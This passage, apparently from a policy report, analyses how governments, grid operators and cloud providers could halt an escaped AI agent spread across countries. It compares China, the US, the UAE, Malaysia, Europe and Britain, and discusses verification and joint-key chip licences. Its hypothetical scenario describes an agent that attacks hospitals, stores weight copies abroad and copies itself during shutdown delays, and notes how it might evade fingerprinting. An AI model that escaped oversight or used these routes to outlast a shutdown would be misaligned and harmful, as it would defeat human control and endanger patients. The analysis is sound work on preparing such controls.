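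The best precedent for a power cut is China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI, uses buildings full of specialized computers. On June 18, 2021, officials in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mines by June 20. Other regions took similar steps, and the computing power of the worldwide Bitcoin network roughly halved between May and early July. No US government has shut down so much computing power so quickly.

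Chinese officials can also cut off electricity to large legitimate users. During a drought in August 2022, Sichuan told factories in 19 of its 21 cities to close for six days to save electricity, and then extended the order. American officials can also ration power in a shortage, but a closure this broad would very likely lead to lawsuits.

Private companies have also cooperated. During China's national university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other companies disabled their chatbots' ability to analyze photos to prevent cheating. Responders would want this kind of selective, simultaneous restriction across competing companies in an emergency. But the companies knew the exam dates months ahead, and the chatbots weren't resisting.

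### The case against

The crackdown on Bitcoin mining is also the best evidence that central orders miss some machines. The University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about a fifth of the world total in September. Its researchers based these figures on miners' internet addresses, and they suspected that some miners had kept working behind foreign relays until they felt safe. The government controlled the grid and the networks, yet it failed to find these machines. They used a lot of electricity, made noise and had to stay in contact with the outside, and a few AI servers would be much easier to hide.

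Local officials had reasons not to investigate miners closely. Sichuan had earlier welcomed miners as buyers for surplus hydropower. In one city in Jiangxi province, the party chief supported a mining company that at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had officials falsify statistics to conceal it. He later received a life sentence for bribery and abuse of power. His punishment may deter others, but the city government kept Beijing from finding out for several years.

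AI data centers give local governments similar motives. China's national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has encouraged data centers in eight regional hubs since 2022, and many local governments built or subsidized others. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data center projects in two years, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Officials who had promised investors a return would be reluctant to shut these sites down for a suspected emergency. An escaped AI system could also more easily run unnoticed on idle machines with few staff.

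Even with a state-owned grid, China's data centers can keep running on backup power after the grid is cut off. The country's design standard for its most critical data centers calls for 12 hours of diesel, or less if deliveries are assured sooner. That is a quarter of the usual American target, but cutting power at the substation would still leave an AI system half a day to copy itself unless the carriers also cut its connections.

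If a suspected AI agent is running on Alibaba's cloud, the Chinese government can have the carriers and the grid company cut off whole buildings, but it needs Alibaba's help to suspend a single customer. A call from Beijing could get the attention of Alibaba's engineers faster, but it wouldn't shorten the technical work.

China's advantage therefore depends on the task. It is large for disconnecting a province or the whole country, because a few state carriers control the gateways and the law already provides for such an order. China could probably also cut grid power to dozens of sites faster than the United States could. There is little reason to expect either country to be faster at stopping one agent at a cooperative cloud provider, and an American provider may have an edge because it can act before telling the government.

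Either country could be quicker to decide on a shutdown. OpenAI's responders took hours to act on the July 19 alert, and state ownership wouldn't have helped them recognize the danger sooner. A Chinese manager who needs approval from above may wait for it, and the Cybersecurity Law requires the State Council to approve network restrictions. An American executive can act without permission but may hesitate over the lost revenue. The Chinese precedents involved rioters, miners and factories that officials had identified before giving the order, so these cases are weak evidence of how fast officials would respond to an AI system that was hiding from them.

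## Countries that depend on levers held abroad

In most countries other than the United States and China, more than one government has levers over an AI data center. The host government has authority over the building, the grid and the local carriers. The company that runs the servers answers to its home government, usually the American one. Either government may be able to stop the servers, but by different means and with different side effects.

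### One site, several governments

Suppose an American cloud provider runs a data center near Abu Dhabi, in a building that a local company owns, and an AI agent on its servers starts attacking hospitals in India.

| Lever | Holder | State that can direct the holder | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The provider's headquarters | United States | One customer's machines |
| Local network links | e& and du, the two national carriers | United Arab Emirates | The site's traffic through those carriers |
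| Backbone | The provider | United States | Traffic to the provider's other sites |
| Electricity | The landlord and the utility | United Arab Emirates | A room or the whole building, if the generators are off too |
| Chip license, if one existed | The chip designer or a licensing authority | United States | Every chip that needs the license |

The provider's engineers in the United States can suspend the account within minutes without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi. If they hesitate, the US government can press them by phone, which would be faster than using its legal powers. Those powers include sanctions, which can forbid a company to serve a named customer, and export controls, which can restrict who uses American technology.

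If headquarters refuses to act or has lost control of its software, the Emirati government can order the landlord to cut the power, or send police to make sure it happens. But it can't use the provider's control plane, so unless the provider's local staff have the right permissions, it would have to shut down a whole building to stop one customer. The US government can act through the control plane, but if that fails, somebody has to enter the building, and only the host state can force entry.

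India, where the victims are, has none of these levers. It can ask the other two governments for help and block the agent's traffic on its own networks, though the agent may bypass the block with a relay.

A license scheme run by an American chip designer would let the US government stop a site abroad without the host country's consent. This would be useful if the host country refused to act, but it might also lead that country to refuse to buy such chips.

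A site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, can involve even more governments. Four have some leverage over it if the customer is a Chinese company. Much of Johor's international traffic passes through Singapore, which could cut it, and Beijing can press the company's staff to stop the jobs they control on the rented servers.

### Services cut off from abroad

Overlapping control helps when everyone wants the same machine stopped. It became a political issue because providers also cut off customers who had done nothing to them.

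**Nayara Energy** runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. Rosneft, a Russian oil company, owns 49% of Nayara. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later its employees lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the European rules. Microsoft said it was talking with the EU about how to keep the service going, and it restored access by July 30.

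The pressure in this case came from neither the host state nor Microsoft's home state. Microsoft's large European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions, which probably explains its caution. The authorities in any large market can threaten a provider that operates everywhere, so the table for Abu Dhabi is incomplete for such a provider.

**The International Criminal Court** in The Hague is a more disputed case. In February 2025, the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

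Microsoft denies that it cut off the court, but not that Khan lost his account. Its statement leaves open who disabled the account, which the court's own administrators could have done. A customer's administrator can remove one user and leave everyone else connected, but a provider that fears breaking sanctions may prefer to suspend the whole organization.

A much larger cut-off affected AI models directly in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily apply a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide late on June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, according to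 The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It restored access after the government relaxed the controls on June 30, according to Fortune (2026).

The Anthropic case is encouraging for emergency planners but alarming for countries whose hospitals and companies used the models. A single letter to one company stopped customers on every continent from using two leading models, without any foreign government's help, and the company could later restore access. The case is only a limited guide for planners, though, because Anthropic complied, its systems worked, and the order dealt only with access.

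### What a sovereign cloud changes

European governments and companies have responded by buying "sovereign" clouds, which are meant to keep working even if a foreign government objects. Providers use "sovereign" for several different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can suspend a workload | What the US government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European region of a global cloud | An ordinary Microsoft or Amazon region | The provider, from its headquarters | Press the provider to suspend the customer |
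| Separate cloud with an American owner | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The provider's staff in the EU | Press the parent company |
| American software run by a European company | Bleu and S3NS in France, Delos in Germany | The European operator | Block updates and support |
| European company with its own software | OVHcloud, Scaleway | The European operator | Block sales of new chips |

Keeping data in Europe does not by itself prevent a suspension, because the control plane still accepts commands from the provider's headquarters. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds stops the provider from reading the data, but the provider can still switch off the machine.

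In January 2026, Amazon opened a cloud in the German state of Brandenburg that it designed to keep operating if it loses contact with the rest of the company. The cloud has its own control plane, customer accounts and billing, and Amazon employs EU residents to run it. An engineer in Seattle should therefore be unable to suspend a customer there. But Amazon still owns the subsidiary that runs the cloud, and nobody has tested in court whether the subsidiary's German managers could refuse an instruction that the US government had forced on the parent company.

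Under the third arrangement, the American firm gives up the control plane. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software, and the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. Microsoft and Google could stop sending updates, but the machines would keep running while security flaws accumulated over weeks or months. Withholding updates would be a serious threat to a bank, but it could not stop an AI system within hours.

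Microsoft has also tried to reassure customers who stay on its ordinary cloud. In April 2025 it promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use.

Europe's rules on cloud sovereignty mostly concern ownership and purchasing. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which S3NS received in December 2025, limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of the company and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. In October 2025, the European Commission published a scale for rating the sovereignty of the cloud services it buys. The EU's Data Act, in force for cloud contracts since September 2025, lets a customer leave a provider with at most two months' notice, normally followed by a 30-day transition. This makes it easier to prepare an alternative in advance, but the process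 is too slow to respond to a suspension, which takes minutes.

A country with a sovereign cloud can still depend on a foreign AI model. If a hospital's software runs on OVHcloud but sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's service, Anthropic can cut off access, as it did in June. To remove that dependence, the European operator needs its own copy of the weights, but the developer then can't withdraw that copy if it discovers the model is dangerous.

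### The British argument over a kill switch

In debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, British politicians have argued about both how to shut down a dangerous AI system and how to avoid being shut off by someone else. The bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to large data centers.

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system. He drafted it with the campaign group ControlAI (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*), and 11 MPs from several parties signed it. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) requires reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk. Data center operators would have to install the equipment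 needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The High Court could later cancel the measures or award compensation.

Sobel's plan fills two gaps in the American AI Kill Switch Act, which contains no orders for data center landlords and requires no drills. But the plan covers only AI systems "made available" to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. That arguably excludes an agent that has copied itself to a few rented servers, because it isn't available to anyone.

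Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). It told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the country (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). He expects the decisive systems to come from the United States.

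The government's reason is sound when the model runs in Virginia, because a British order would cut off British users but leave the machines running. It is much weaker for an agent on servers in London. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data center market. Nobody abroad could send police into those buildings. The amendment's supporters don't need to show that Britain can stop AI everywhere, only that some of the machines that might one day have to be shut down could be in Britain.

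Ministers have supported some new powers. A week before the rejection, they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). The government's amendments, in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026), would let ministers order essential service providers to stop using or disable a supplier's product, even if the supplier is abroad. Such an order could disconnect a British power company from a foreign AI service, but the AI system would keep running.

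In October the government proposed another clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let officials inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalize those that refused. She also points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer and depends on American and Chinese models. That dependence weakens the threat of penalties, because the harshest one, shutting a developer out of the British market, would also hurt the developer's British customers.

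Britain also depends on foreign companies for cloud computing. In the June 16 debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited a competition authority estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). She said the government doesn't track how much it relies on the two companies, and gave the Fable 5 order, then four days old, as a reason to worry. MPs nevertheless voted 255 to 77 against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

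Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed a kill switch but told ITPro that foreign providers already have one over Britain. A survey by Proton found that 74% of respondents feared losing access to services. Both companies sell alternatives to those providers, so the Nayara and Anthropic cases are better evidence that the risk is real.

### The price of local control

Local control makes a political cut-off less likely and an emergency halt harder. Suppose the United States and a host state can each stop a site alone. Each has a 90% chance of acting in time in a real emergency, and a 2% chance in any year of cutting the site off for political reasons. If they act independently, the chance that at least one stops a dangerous system is

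$$1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$$

and the yearly chance of a political cut-off is

$$1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4\%$$

If the host moves the site to a cloud that Washington can't reach, the risk of being cut off falls from 4% to 2%, but the chance that nobody stops the dangerous system rises from 1% to 10%. The host's officials could also ask a local operator to suspend one account, where before they might have had to cut power to the whole building, a practical benefit that these figures don't include.

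The more countries a system runs in, the more separate national operators reduce the chance of halting it. If one American provider controls the sites in three countries, a single decision at its headquarters can halt all three, and the chance of a halt is 90% on the same assumption. If each country has its own operator, all three have to act, and the chance falls to about 73%.

Promises made to reassure customers can also slow a halt. Microsoft has promised its European cloud customers that it will contest suspension orders in court, which could delay an emergency order it disagreed with. The promise doesn't prevent Microsoft from cutting off a dangerous customer on its own judgment.

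A sovereign operator could recover some of the lost speed by agreeing in advance to act on authenticated warnings from a foreign developer. It would suspend the model named in a warning while its own staff checked the evidence. The operator would need the right to refuse or reverse the suspension, because otherwise the developer's government could cut off the service by pressuring the developer to send a warning.

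## How the spread of control shapes a joint response

When an AI system runs in several countries, a different party has to act at each site, and the system survives until the last one has finished. In one hypothetical scenario, a harmful agent uses a trillion-parameter model on rented servers in Virginia, France and the Malaysian state of Johor. It breaks into hospitals in several countries and demands money. It has also stored a copy of its weights with a Chinese cloud provider, but nobody has started an instance there yet.

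| Site | Quickest lever | Holder | What the holder needs | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Suspending the account | American cloud provider | The address and time of an attack | Convincing the staff on duty |
| France | Suspending the account | French cloud provider | The same, from a sender it can trust | Confirming that a foreign warning is genuine |
| Johor | Cutting power to a cage | Owner of the colocation building | The tenant's name and the cage's location | Tracing the agent through a reseller that doesn't answer |
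| China | Freezing the account that holds the weights | Chinese cloud provider | The account name or a fingerprint of the file | Agreement between two governments |

The Chinese site is the hardest because storing a file, unlike launching an attack, gives the provider no reason to suspect the account. Responders could send the provider a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file, and the provider could search its storage for a match without receiving the weights. The search would fail if the agent had encrypted the file or changed a single bit.

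The provider would probably want approval from Chinese officials before acting on an American request. Those officials have their own reasons to help. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes as a sign that the government is seriously considering AI catastrophes. But the request would reveal to Chinese officials where to find the weights of an American model, so American officials might hesitate to send it.

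### The slowest site sets the time

The times below are assumptions. They start at the first alarm, and responders work on all four sites in parallel.

| Site | Tracing | Deciding | Carrying out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| France | 1 hour | 3 hours | 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Johor | 12 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour | 19 hours |
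| China | 6 hours | 48 hours | 10 minutes | 54 hours 10 minutes |

The last running instance stops after 19 hours, but the agent could start again from the Chinese copy until somebody freezes it. A full halt therefore takes as long as the slowest site:

$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4) = 54 \text{ hours } 10 \text{ minutes}$$

A faster American provider wouldn't shorten this at all. Halving the time the two governments need to agree would shorten it by a day.

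Acting in Virginia first also warns the other copies. The French copy could detect within seconds that the Virginia servers had stopped answering, and its provider would not suspend it for another two and a half hours. Sending 500 GB of weights at 10 gigabits per second takes about seven minutes, so the French copy could send them to 22 new places, one after another, in that time.

Responders could instead wait until all four lever holders are ready and act everywhere at once. The Virginia servers would then go on attacking hospitals for another 52.5 hours. Let *H* be the harm those servers do per hour, *s* the probability that stopping them first makes the other copies spread, and *X* the extra harm if they do. Stopping Virginia first is better when

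$$52.5 \times H > s \times X$$

If *s* is 50%, waiting makes sense only if the spread would do more harm than the Virginia servers do in 105 hours. Responders who see patients in danger would probably not wait.

The providers in Virginia and France might be able to slow the agent without alerting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer text requests but can't take part in a training run spread over many sites. A cloud provider could put a similar cap on the agent's outside connections. At 1 megabit per second, 500 GB would take 46 days to send, while ordinary text would still get through. The providers could apply the cap as soon as they found the agent, then suspend the agent together later.

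Even with the cap, the attacks on hospitals would continue, and a short message would be enough to start the copy in China. Freezing that copy first would be safest, but that step takes the longest.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The two days the scenario allows for a decision in China are a guess, but a RAND exercise suggests why the two governments might need them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Groups of 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the US president in a crisis. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere the rest.

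In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and the participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories.

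The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

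They thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely. All four groups therefore wanted a faster way to find out who or what had carried out an attack.

The same problem would arise in the scenario if the Chinese copy started running. The hospitals' logs would lead to addresses in China, as they would after an attack by the Chinese state. The records that could be used to tell the two apart would be on the Chinese provider's servers, so American officials would need China's help to find out whether the Chinese state was responsible.

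The participants thought some measures made sense no matter who was to blame. These "no-regret" options included isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications. Suspending the account in Virginia would also qualify, but it might warn the remaining copies.

In the second half, all the groups wanted to attack the rogue agent but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All the groups also questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of vehicles, robots and infrastructure controls, and asked for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems.

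Every group said a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, would help. The participants also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. These aims conflict, because a military move meant as deterrence could convince Beijing that the rogue AI story was a pretext.

All the roles were American, so the exercise offers some evidence of how US officials might reason but little evidence of how Chinese officials would respond. In the second half, the organizers also told participants that an AI was to blame, which made cooperation easier than it might be in a real crisis, when the cause might remain in dispute for weeks.

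### Preparing an alert that others will believe

Governments and developers can act on a warning faster if they already agree on what counts as an emergency. In their RAND report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents, Somani and colleagues recommend that the two groups adopt a shared definition and detection criteria. They want developers to write down how staff should escalate a warning, and to rehearse it regularly. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and keep better track of computing resources. Finally, they call for more coordination between countries, including between their AI safety institutes.

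Governments could use the five-level warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology as a common trigger. The signs at Level 4 include widespread incidents in deployed systems, evidence that a system is strategically hiding its behavior, and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain. Governments that agreed to warn each other at Level 4 would still have time to act. However, the scale is based largely on incidents in deployed systems, so officials might disagree about how to rate an escape from an internal test, such as the one at OpenAI.

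The United States and China took a step toward such warnings in 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Within a week, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese wording as "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". This wording commits the two sides to talk but doesn't oblige either to switch anything off.

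The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models. A working channel would help US officials find the right person in Beijing faster, but that person would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

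Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may be a looser description of the same understanding. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers the launch of military operations and would not help anyone stop an escaped agent.

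A wider agreement looks less likely. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, complains that China hasn't publicly said what it wants from its dialogue with the United States, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda. Earlier in the year, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't order a shutdown.

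### Checking that another state has switched a site off

If either China or the United States reported that it had shut down a site, the other would want proof. The ratings below are rough judgments for a data center that normally draws 100 megawatts.

| Method | Needs the host's help | How sure it is for the whole site | How sure it is for one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Yes | High, if somebody also checks the generators | Very low |
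| Heat imaging | No | Fairly high in clear weather | None |
| Cameras | Yes | High for the racks in view | High if its unplugged cables are in view |
| Inspection | Yes | High | High on the day of the visit |

Power draw is a good measure of whether a large site is running, but the reading has to come from the host country's utility or from a meter that both sides trust. At 100 megawatts, a meter accurate to 0.2% can be off by up to 200 kilowatts, which is enough to hide 20 eight-chip servers. A site that draws no power from the grid may still be running on diesel. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to infer from power use what chips are doing if a well-resourced state is trying to hide it, but it is much easier to tell whether a whole building is on or off.

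Heat imaging can reveal a data center that is secretly running on diesel generators. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the generators give off more. Satellites can detect this heat without anyone's permission, though not through clouds. The two American Landsat satellites together pass over a given place about every eight days, and each pixel of their thermal images covers an area about 100 meters on a side. These images are too coarse to pick out a rack and too infrequent for the first days of an emergency. Commercial or military satellites may do better, but a few servers in an otherwise cold building would still be hard to detect.

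Cameras can show that nobody has reconnected or moved the machines in view, but they can't show anything about machines elsewhere. The host could replay old footage, so the state doing the checking might choose a number and immediately ask a guard to hold it up to the camera.

An inspector can open a rack, confirm that both power circuits are disconnected and seal the breakers. Scher and Thiergart say that inspections could begin immediately, without new technology, if the host grants access. During an emergency, negotiating access could take days unless the two states had already agreed on it. Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. They also recommend whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which could reveal a site that satellite surveillance has missed.

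None of these methods works on the copy in China, because a file on a disk draws no power and gives off no heat. An inspector could watch somebody destroy the disk but couldn't prove that nobody had copied it first. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count the difficulty of proving a negative among the main obstacles to checking AI agreements. They judge that states couldn't currently verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies. On whether states could do so after five years of serious work, they answer "maybe", compared with "yes" for rules about what data centers compute.

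### Arranging control in advance

The simplest arrangement is for each state to act on its own sites. It needs no treaty or new hardware, and no foreign government gains the power to switch off another country's computers. It would work well if every host state wanted the agent gone, which is plausible when the agent attacks hospitals everywhere. It fails if one host state hides the problem or keeps a copy of the agent. Harack and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret, so states can't count on each other to report even very serious accidents.

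Cloud providers could also act directly on authenticated alerts from each other or from developers, which might let the French provider suspend the agent as quickly as the American one. The main risk is a false or forged alert, sent by a competitor to harm a rival or by an AI system with stolen credentials. If 20 firms could each send alerts, and each had a 5% chance of sending a false one in a given year, the chance of at least one false alert would be

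$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Requiring a second firm to confirm each alert would prevent many mistakes but would slow the response somewhat. It wouldn't speed up the slowest site, because the Chinese provider would probably still wait for its government.

If the chips at all four sites had an off-switch under joint control, one decision could stop them all. Several parties would each hold a key, and a chip would need signatures from some of them to renew its license. Suppose five parties decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency and a 2% chance in any year of refusing for political reasons.

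| Signatures a license needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a stop in a real emergency | Yearly chance of a political stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 94% | 0.008% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 33% | Almost zero |

These rows quantify a dilemma that Harack and colleagues describe. A state that can trigger the switch alone can use it as a weapon in a war or trade dispute. If small groups of states can veto its use, the switch may almost never work, much as the permanent members' vetoes limit the UN Security Council. Requiring three signatures looks like a good compromise, but only if the parties are independent. If three of the five are allies that always vote together, the yearly chance of a political stop rises to 2%, and the chance of a stop in a real emergency falls to 80%. China would be unlikely to accept a scheme in which the United States and two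 allies held three of the keys, and the United States would object if China and two allies held them.

Both governments would also have to trust the chips themselves, which would require access to design secrets that chip makers guard closely. Harack and colleagues consider it more promising to use separate hardware around the chip, which both sides could inspect without learning those secrets.

Joint keys might not be faster. With daily licenses and a two-day reserve, the last chips would stop about 18 hours after the Chinese provider in the scenario froze the stored weights.
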